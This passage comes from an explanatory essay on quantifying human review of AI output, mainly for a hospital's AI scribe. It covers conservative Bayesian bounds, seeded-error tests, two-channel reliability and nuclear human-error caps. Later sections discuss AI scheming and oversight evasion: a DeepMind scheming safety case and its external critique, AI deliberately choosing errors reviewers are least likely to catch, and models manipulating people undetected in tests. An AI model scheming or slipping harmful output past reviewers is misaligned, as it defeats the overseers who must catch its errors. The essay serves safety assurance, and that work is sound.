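[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*].

The chance of a miss on the next error is the average of the two rates, *y* and *z*, weighted by how well each fits the clean record. The assessor then chooses the *z* that makes this chance as large as possible. A very high *z* raises it little because a clean record would be very unlikely at that rate, and so does a *z* just above *y* because the two rates are nearly equal. After 300 clean trials with *y* at 1%, the worst *z* is about 1.3%, and the chance of a miss on the next error is about 1.01%.

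The table gives the result for a doubt of 5% and two different beliefs.

| Clean trials | Belief: *m* is at most 1% | Belief: *m* is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.95% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.18% | 0.28% |
| 50 | 1.04% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1.02% | 0.12% |
| 300 | 1.01% | 0.11% |

In the first column, the hospital gets close to its 1% with 50 clean trials instead of 299, but those trials have mostly removed the doubt about the belief and have not confirmed it. In the second column, 300 clean trials appear to support a miss rate of about 0.11%. By themselves they support only 1%, and the tenfold improvement comes entirely from the assessor's belief. Showing 0.1% without a prior takes 2,995 clean trials.

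A clean test of this size can't check such a belief. Clinicians who miss 0.1% of errors have a 74% chance of catching 300 in a row, and those who miss 0.2% have a 55% chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Kaur makes a similar point about rare harmful outputs from AI models, where a clean result is almost as probable if the failure exists as if it doesn't. If the clinicians' true rate is 0.5%, they will still pass the test 22% of the time, and when they do, the hospital will report a figure nearly five times too low. The method is called "conservative" because of how it fills in what the assessor left unsaid, but it assumes the stated belief is true.

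The belief also has to come from somewhere other than the test. If a hospital is 95% confident because its clinicians caught 299 errors in a row, it cannot count those 299 trials again as further evidence. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and Salako and Zhao found that even slight doubt about independence can undo much of what a long clean record seems to show.

The method is stricter than it needs to be in another respect. The result never falls below *y*, however long the clean record, because the worst prior gives no probability to lower rates. An assessor with a uniform prior would put the chance of a miss at 0.33% after 300 clean trials, a third of the conservative figure. Bishop and colleagues accept that a real expert would eventually believe the rate is below *y*. They suggest that the expert could state a second belief about some lower rate, but warn that people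 are poor at judging such small probabilities. The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that maximises the chance of missing the next error differs from the prior that minimises the chance of a year without misses, so the hospital would have to repeat the calculation for each claim.

### Several beliefs, and a few misses

Later papers each solved one version of the problem by its own method. Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* gives a general solution for the probability that a system handles a given number of future cases without failure. The assessor divides the range of possible failure probabilities, from 0 to 1, into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. The solution also covers tests in which failures occurred. The worst prior consistent with the stated probabilities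 always puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of its ends. With more and narrower intervals, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian updating with a full prior.

They compare this with a uniform prior in an example where the assessor wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. The conservative assessor agrees with the uniform prior only on the probability of each of three intervals: failure rates below 1 in a million, from there to a cut-off, and above the cut-off. The last column gives ranges because they used three cut-offs between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

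| Failures in the test | Demands needed with a uniform prior | Demands needed with the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | about 39,000 to 47,000 |
| 1 | 9,229 | about 52,000 to 63,000 |
| 2 | 13,855 | about 76,000 to 86,000 |

Both assessors put more than 99.9% of their belief on failure rates above the cut-off. The uniform prior spreads that belief evenly, so almost all of it is on high rates that the test soon rules out. The worst prior puts all of it on the single rate that is hardest to rule out, so overcoming it takes about ten times as many clean demands.

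If the clinicians miss an error, a single prior belief about their miss rate may no longer give a useful bound. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that they miss at most 1% of errors, and they miss one of 300. That belief allows a 95% chance that they never miss an error and a 5% chance that their miss rate is as close to 100% as one likes. The observed miss rules out the first possibility, so the worst-case chance that they miss the next error is 100%, however many others they catch.

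Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that the method can be only as reassuring as the stated beliefs allow. An assessor can avoid it by stating a belief that the rate is low but *not* zero. Suppose the assessor gives a 5% chance to miss rates below 0.1%, 90% to those between 0.1% and 1%, and 5% to anything higher. After one miss in 300, the worst-case figure is about 1.01%. The lower end of that middle interval is easier to justify for human reviewers than for software, since everyone agrees that people sometimes miss things. The upper end is as hard to justify as before. Salako and Muhammad caution that the stated beliefs strongly influence the result at very high reliability, so assessors need to be able to defend them.

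### A channel that may have no faults

A prior belief that a system may be perfect can justify much lower failure rates than testing can. Bishop and colleagues consider this belief, and Salako and Muhammad's general solution also covers it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a program fails on at most 1% of cases, including a 50% chance that it has no faults. After 300 clean trials, the worst-case chance of failure on the next case is about 0.09%, compared with 1.01% without the belief in perfection. The probability that the program is fault-free may rise only from 50% to about 52%, because the other 45% of the assessor's confidence can be in failure rates too low for 300 trials to reveal. A perfect program passes every test, so a long enough clean record makes perfection more probable than any fixed failure rate above zero, however small the assessor's initial probability of perfection.

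*On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) traces this idea to Jeffreys, who saw more than a century ago that a prior may need a separate lump of probability at exactly zero. A smooth prior such as a beta distribution gives no probability to any single value, so no number of clean trials can then make a miss rate of exactly zero likely.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, solve the problem of multiplying two failure rates by using the possibility that one channel is perfect. They consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can bring a plant to a safe state. Channel A is complicated and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in a way that matters, however long people use it. At Sizewell B, the main protection system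 had about 100,000 lines of code, and the backup was a much simpler hard-wired design.

The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, that can't happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent property of B and does not vary from one demand to the next, so learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

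system failure ≤ *p*A × *p*B,

where *p*A is the probability that A fails on a demand and *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect. The covariance that spoils the product of two ordinary failure rates does not arise, because *p*B is not a rate of failure on demands, some of which are harder than others.

This holds if the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, which can be linked, for example because both channels' designers may have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes, and the bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B, where the capitals stand for the assessor's estimates. With 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with 10⁻³ for B and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The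 tenfold improvement in B cuts the total by less than half because common causes now account for almost all of it.

### Why a person cannot be the perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby open with the saying that two heads are better than one and the example of a colleague who reviews one's work. One might likewise treat the scribe as channel A and the clinician as channel B. On that reading, if the scribe is wrong 1% of the time and the hospital is 99% sure that the clinician is perfect, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 10,000, as the safety case claims.

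But nobody can be 99% sure, or even 1% sure, that a clinician is perfect. Every group of physicians, radiologists and baggage screeners that researchers have tested missed things, though perhaps not every individual did. The probability that a clinician is imperfect is effectively 1, so the bound becomes 1% × 1, which is the scribe's own error rate and no lower than it would be without review.

The evidence needed to claim perfection does not exist for people. Littlewood and Rushby expect it to come from a very simple design, a formal specification of what the channel must do, and a proof that the channel does it. A clinician has no design to inspect, and no one can prove what a clinician will notice. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a final test reveals a single failure, the claim of perfection fails and the developers must replace the whole channel. Perfection also has to be permanent,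 and a clinician who has missed nothing so far may miss something when tired.

The difference between probable perfection and a low miss rate grows with exposure. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives the chance that a system never fails in its lifetime as one reason to estimate the probability that it is imperfect. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, whether it runs for a day or for 30 years. By contrast, clinicians who miss one error in 1,000 have a 37% chance of going a year without a miss at the hospital, and about one chance in 22,000 of going ten years.

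A simple automatic check used alongside the clinician could be a candidate for possible perfection. A short program could block any note that omits an allergy listed in the patient's record. Suppose that 200 of the scribe's 1,000 errors a year are such omissions, and that an assessor puts the chance of any fault in the program at 1%. If common causes are ignored, the expected number that get through is at most two a year, even if clinicians catch none of them. One common cause would be an allergy missing from the record, because neither the scribe nor the program would have that information. The program does nothing about the other 800 errors, so the hospital still needs a measured *m* for those.

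## Which claims about human review can be supported

The hospital group could claim anything from "clinicians catch some errors" to "clinicians miss one error in 10,000". A stricter claim requires more hours of testing and a test that more closely resembles real work. Making the test realistic is often harder than finding the hours.

### What each claim costs

A clinician takes about 4.5 minutes to review a draft. For a seeded error, someone also has to alter the draft, record whether the clinician caught the change and keep the altered draft out of the patient's record. The table gives the time needed for a test in which clinicians miss nothing, at 95% confidence, if each seeded error takes ten minutes of expert time.

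The last column assumes a 2% chance that the seeded errors do not represent the scribe's real errors well and that, if so, clinicians miss 30% of the real errors.

| Claimed bound on *m* | Seeded errors, none missed | Expert time | Unnoticed errors a year under the claim | Expected miss rate, allowing for the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours | 100 | 10.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours | 10 | 1.6% |
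| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours | 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours | 1 in ten years | 0.6% |

An expected miss rate of 2% × 30% = 0.6% remains however many seeds the clinicians catch, because they could catch every seed whether or not the seeds resembled real errors. Going from a 1% claim to a 0.1% claim takes 450 more hours and cuts the expected miss rate by a little over half. The next 4,500 hours lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

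A claim that clinicians miss at most 10% of errors is quick enough to retest after every update of the scribe, even with a safety margin. The radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues missed 2.5 times as many cancers in the clinic as in a concentrated session. To allow for the same factor, the hospital needs to show a miss rate of at most 4% in the test, which takes 74 errors without a miss, or about 12 hours. The claim would fail if clinicians always missed some type of error that nobody had seeded and that made up a tenth of the total. An audit that found 30 real errors would have a 96% chance of including at least one of that type, but it would mean checking about 3,000 drafts, which takes far longer than the test.

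Clinicians may fail the test, though. The physicians, teaching experts and airport screeners in the earlier studies missed between 12% and two thirds of what testers planted, so even a 10% miss rate would be a good result.

Testing a claim of a 1% miss rate takes 50 hours, or about 125 with the same allowance for rare errors. A hospital group could probably manage that once or twice a year. The claim holds only if the seeds cover nearly everything the scribe gets wrong, the clinicians in the test are typical of their colleagues, and the scribe stays the same.

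A large hospital group could also pay for the 500 hours that a claim of 0.1% requires, but it could hardly meet the conditions. With 1,000 errors a year, a type of error that clinicians always miss would make the claim false if it occurred just twice a year. Ladkin and Littlewood describe the same problem in software. Some programs have a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which they stop performing their safety function. If that combination never occurred in the operating record but occasionally occurs in the new use, the record is misleading even though the inputs differ in only that one respect. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that past and future inputs must be identical in distribution, not just similar, and nobody can guarantee that for clinicians and patients.

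Demonstrating a miss rate of 0.01% would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work, and the scribe would change several times before the test ended. A tester's mistake could also spoil the result. If one of the 29,956 alterations left the draft correct, a clinician who rightly signed it would be counted as missing an error.

### Claims that need no small number

Some useful claims avoid these difficulties. One documented case of a clinician correcting a real mistake by the scribe shows that review catches some errors. To show that review catches at least half of them, clinicians need to catch five out of five seeded errors, because clinicians who missed half would catch all five only about 3% of the time. A test with five misses in 20 errors supports the same claim, with an upper limit of about 46% on the miss rate. Catching half would prevent 500 unnoticed errors a year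 at the hospital, and 20 seeds take little more than three hours. The seeds still have to resemble the scribe's errors, but the claim can hold despite a fairly large mismatch.

The hospital can also choose to claim no safety benefit from review. Joint failure cannot exceed *p*, so the safety case then needs evidence only about the scribe. If auditors check 5,000 random drafts and find 50 wrong, the upper limit on *p* is about 1.27%, or 1,270 harmful drafts a year. The audit takes about 375 hours, more than seven times as long as the test for a 1% claim about *m*, and supports a far weaker result. But that result would hold even if clinicians stopped reading the notes. It does depend on auditors finding the errors in their sample, the scribe staying the same, and clinicians not introducing errors into sound drafts. If 1,270 harmful drafts a year is tolerable, the hospital can keep human review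 as an extra precaution and leave it out of the calculation.

### Claims that reviewing hours cannot buy

No test can show exact independence, a dependence ratio ρ of precisely 1, because more data narrow the interval around ρ without reducing it to a point. No safety case needs it, however. A hospital that has bounded *m* directly can ignore ρ, and one that has shown ρ to be at most 2 can bound *m* by doubling its limit on the baseline miss rate *u*, provided it allows for the chance that the two limits do not both hold.

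No test can show that a reviewer is perfect, or that clinicians will catch a kind of error nobody has thought of yet.

A test on seeded errors is also a poor guide to how often reviewers would miss errors that an AI chose deliberately. The scribe doesn't try to get its mistakes past the clinician, but a system trying to slip something harmful through would pick whatever the reviewer was least likely to notice. The reviewer's miss rate could then be close to 100%, even if it was 1% on seeded errors.

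### A safety case that relied on oversight without measuring it

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Its tests indicated that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither ability.

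The demand for exceptional stealth depends on an assumption about human review. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that its AI systems would face comparable oversight. This implies that reviewers rarely miss sabotage by anyone less skilled, but it doesn't give a value for *m*.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objects to this premise on five grounds, after about four person-months spent examining the argument. DeepMind did not specify the oversight, so outsiders cannot tell who reviews what, who may approve it or how quickly anyone can intervene. Ordinary oversight has also failed in cases that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and faulty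 code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes in 2012, losing over $460 million.

The other objections concern the reviewers' task. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and many copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Commercial pressure and growing trust tend to weaken scrutiny over time. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias and fatigue, and they can be manipulated. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

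The accidents are good evidence against the premise that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, but they are individual cases, so a rate can't be calculated from them. The manipulation test provides the closest thing in the dispute to a measured miss rate, which is high but covers only one kind of task. DeepMind had listed several of these weaknesses itself but, according to Barrett and colleagues, had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

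DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues quote no reply to their objections. They praise the company for publishing the argument, but say they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

### Limits that regulators place on human action

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with safety cases that depend on people, and they do not accept whatever number the calculation produces. Under *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, inspectors look for a "human performance limiting value", which caps the credit a safety case can claim for human action in one sequence of faults. The plant's operator has to justify the value it uses.

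ONR gives two reasons for the cap. Heavy workload or a poor safety culture can make several actions less reliable at once, even ones that seem unrelated. And when the calculated combined probability of error is very low, errors that nobody predicted may be more likely than the ones in the calculation. The 0.6% in the table of claims, which remained however long the test was, is an example of the second problem.

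American practice is similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a five-step method for estimating human error, and the last step is a "minimum value cutoff". Guidance for US reactors also suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, reports that the models behind such figures rest on sparse data from real events, so people are sceptical of very low results. It also found no consensus among organisations on how to set minimum values.

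The figure of 1 in 100,000 applies to a whole sequence, which may involve several people and a good deal of time, so it would be a very generous limit for one clinician reading one note. A cap would matter most where a hospital wanted to multiply the miss rates of several human checks. If the hospital capped the credit for all human checks together at a miss rate of 0.1%, a clinician and a pharmacist who each miss 1% of errors would be credited with a combined miss rate of 0.1%, not the 0.01% that multiplication gives.

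Two other points in the guide apply directly to human review of AI. ONR asks inspectors to check whether people might rely so much on automatic protection that they stop performing the actions the safety case claims for them. ONR also advises caution about taking an error probability from operating records alone, because people may under-report failures. ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), written for it by the consultancy Frazer-Nash, concludes that the usual methods predate computer interfaces and can perform poorly for work on a screen. A safety case therefore has to rely more on showing that the designers looked for likely errors and reduced them.

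Limits on software are less consistent. The old British nuclear guidelines had a floor of 1 in 10,000 per demand. IEC 61508 defines four levels for functions that act on demand, and Ladkin and Littlewood list the same four failure limits for them as in the table of claims, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. They find it odd that software inherits a reliability target from the function it performs, but the standard recommends development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets the target. They know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated this adequately to assessors. A safety case has the same gap if it assigns human review a miss rate because a review procedure exists.

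### A study that reports how good review has to be

A safety case can also treat review as an assumption and calculate how much depends on it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI company Scale AI about AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They gave 16 agent systems the same 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave its confidence in each answer. Answers above a confidence threshold were accepted without review, and the rest were to go to a human reviewer. The target was for at least 76% of the final answers to be correct.

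Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, froze it, and tested it on the other 375. The benchmark does not include a human review of every case that the threshold would send to one, so they assumed that reviewers get 90% of those cases right. Overall reliability is then

(share accepted × success on accepted answers) + (share reviewed × 0.9).

Anthropic's Sonnet 5, for example, had 70.4% of its answers accepted, and about 84% of those were right. The 95% lower limit on that success rate is 79.5%, so the lower limit on the overall success rate is 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 82.6%, which is well above 76%. The calculation uses 0.9 as if it were known exactly. Chatrath and colleagues say that they attach no statistical confidence to this figure and that every result is conditional on it.

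They then solve the equation the other way. If the total has to be 76%, how good must review be? For Sonnet 5 the answer is (0.76 − 0.560)/0.296, or 67.7%. They report this break-even value for each system. Here are five of the 16:

| System | Share of cases reviewed | Lower limit on reliability | Weakest review that still meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
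| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

The last column is more informative than the pass or fail result. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna both qualify, but GPT-5.5 would still qualify if reviewers got only two thirds of their cases right, while GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if they got 88% right. GLM-5.2 sends so few cases to review that even perfect reviewers would raise its lower limit only to about 73.6%.

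The Gemini-3.1-Pro result shows a weakness in the method. Every case goes to a reviewer, so the system's reliability is simply the 90% assumed for reviewers, and its lower limit is also 90%, with no uncertainty. The more a system relies on this unmeasured assumption, the better supported its result looks. Chatrath and colleagues note that this case is not a real deployment, but the same effect occurs to a lesser degree wherever reviewers handle many cases.

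The assumed success rate of review also changes how much work reviewers have. Across the 16 systems and 31 targets, assuming 90% success meant sending an average of 53% of cases to reviewers. Assuming 80% raised the average to 76%, and every case went to review in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target.

Review success differs from 1 − *m* because some of the answers that reach a reviewer are already right. If Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5% of all cases, as it was in the half used to choose the threshold, about 46% of the answers sent to review were right and 54% were wrong. If reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, they can miss about 60% of the wrong answers and still reach the break-even of 67.7%. That is a modest requirement, but reviewers who missed two thirds of errors, as physicians did in the experiment with AI-drafted replies, would have a success rate of about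 64%, and Sonnet 5 would no longer qualify.

A requirement this low takes few cases to check. If reviewers got 18 of 20 cases right, the lower limit on their success rate would be about 72%, above the 67.7% required. Chatrath and colleagues recommend putting that measured lower limit into the formula in place of the assumed rate. This limit and the limit on accepted answers can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined statement has a confidence of at least 90%. The test would have to use cases that the system is unsure about, because these may be harder for people too.

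### Fitting the claim to the evidence

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that a claim specify the exact property, the assumptions it depends on and the level claimed. If a system is dependable only when people act in a certain way, the evidence should include the probability that they do. The claim "Clinicians miss at most 1% of the AI scribe's errors" gives a property and a level, but not which errors or which version of the scribe it covers, how long it applies, or what would make the hospital withdraw it.

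The hospital can start with a break-even value for *m*. Suppose it decides that patients' safety requires at most 100 unnoticed errors a year. With 1,000 wrong drafts a year, clinicians can miss 10%. If they then catch all 299 seeded errors in a test, the upper limit on *m* for the seeded types is 1%, which leaves a margin for mistaken assumptions. For example, even if clinicians missed every error of the types nobody seeded, those types could make up about 9% of all errors before *m* reached 10%. A hospital that claims a miss rate of 1% would have no such margin from the same test.

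Separate limits for each type of error make it clearer where the evidence is thin. In the earlier invented example, 20% of the scribe's errors were wrong doses, 60% were omissions and 20% were statements credited to the wrong person. Suppose clinicians catch 299 seeded wrong doses and 29 omissions without a miss, and nobody tests the last type. The limits are then 1%, 10% and 100%, and the overall limit on *m* is

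0.2 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 26.2%.

Testing another 29 seeds of the untested type would take about five hours and lower the total to 8.2%. A 10% limit for dose errors would have taken 29 seeds. Testing them down to 1% took 45 more hours and lowers the total by only 1.8 percentage points, though the hospital may still want that test because a wrong dose can do more damage. All three limits hold together with at least 85% confidence. Each error type's share of the errors has to come from an audit.

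A time limit on the claim deals with changes in the scribe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state how long a safety case is valid and which changes would end it. They note that DeepMind's argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. A scribe's vendor is in a similar position, since every improvement in fluency may make the remaining errors harder to notice. If only an assumption changes, such as the success rate of review, Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from the stored results, but they run the agents again after a material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases. If the hospital repeats its test for each quarterly update, a 10% claim takes about 20 hours a year, a 1% claim about 200, and a 0.1% claim 2,000, which is a full-time job.

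Between tests, the hospital can keep seeding errors and state in advance which result would make it withdraw the claim. Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection rate of seeded errors among the measures that show whether review is more than a formality, along with the time spent on each case and how often reviewers override the AI. They also want organisations to set concrete failure thresholds for stopping or rolling back a system.

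Suppose the hospital seeds 20 errors a week, about one in every 100 drafts, and claims that clinicians miss at most 10% of errors. It will withdraw the claim if they miss four or more of the 80 seeds in any four-week period. If their true miss rate is 1%, the hospital has a little under a 1% chance of needlessly withdrawing the claim in each period, or about 11% over a year. If the rate rises to 10%, it has about a 96% chance of withdrawing the claim within one full period, during which clinicians miss about eight of the scribe's real errors. The seeding takes a little over three hours of expert time a week.

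The threshold is useful only if the hospital has already decided what to do once misses reach it. Until clinicians pass a new test, the safety case can no longer rely on the claim and has to assume that all 1,000 errors a year go unnoticed. If the hospital cannot accept that even for a few weeks, it needs a second reader on standby or has to switch the scribe off. Managers who have arranged neither will be tempted to explain the four misses away.

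The hospital's original claim might then become: "For the current version of the scribe, and for no more than three months, clinicians miss at most 10% of wrong doses, omissions and statements credited to the wrong person. We will stop relying on review if they miss four of the 80 errors seeded in any four weeks." About 60 hours of testing without a miss would support the 10% figure, together with an audit showing that these three types cover nearly all of the scribe's errors. Under this claim, about 100 errors a year could go unnoticed, compared with 10 under the first version. If that is too many, the group will probably gain more from reducing the scribe's errors, or from adding an automatic check for one common type, than from trying to prove that its clinicians miss fewer.
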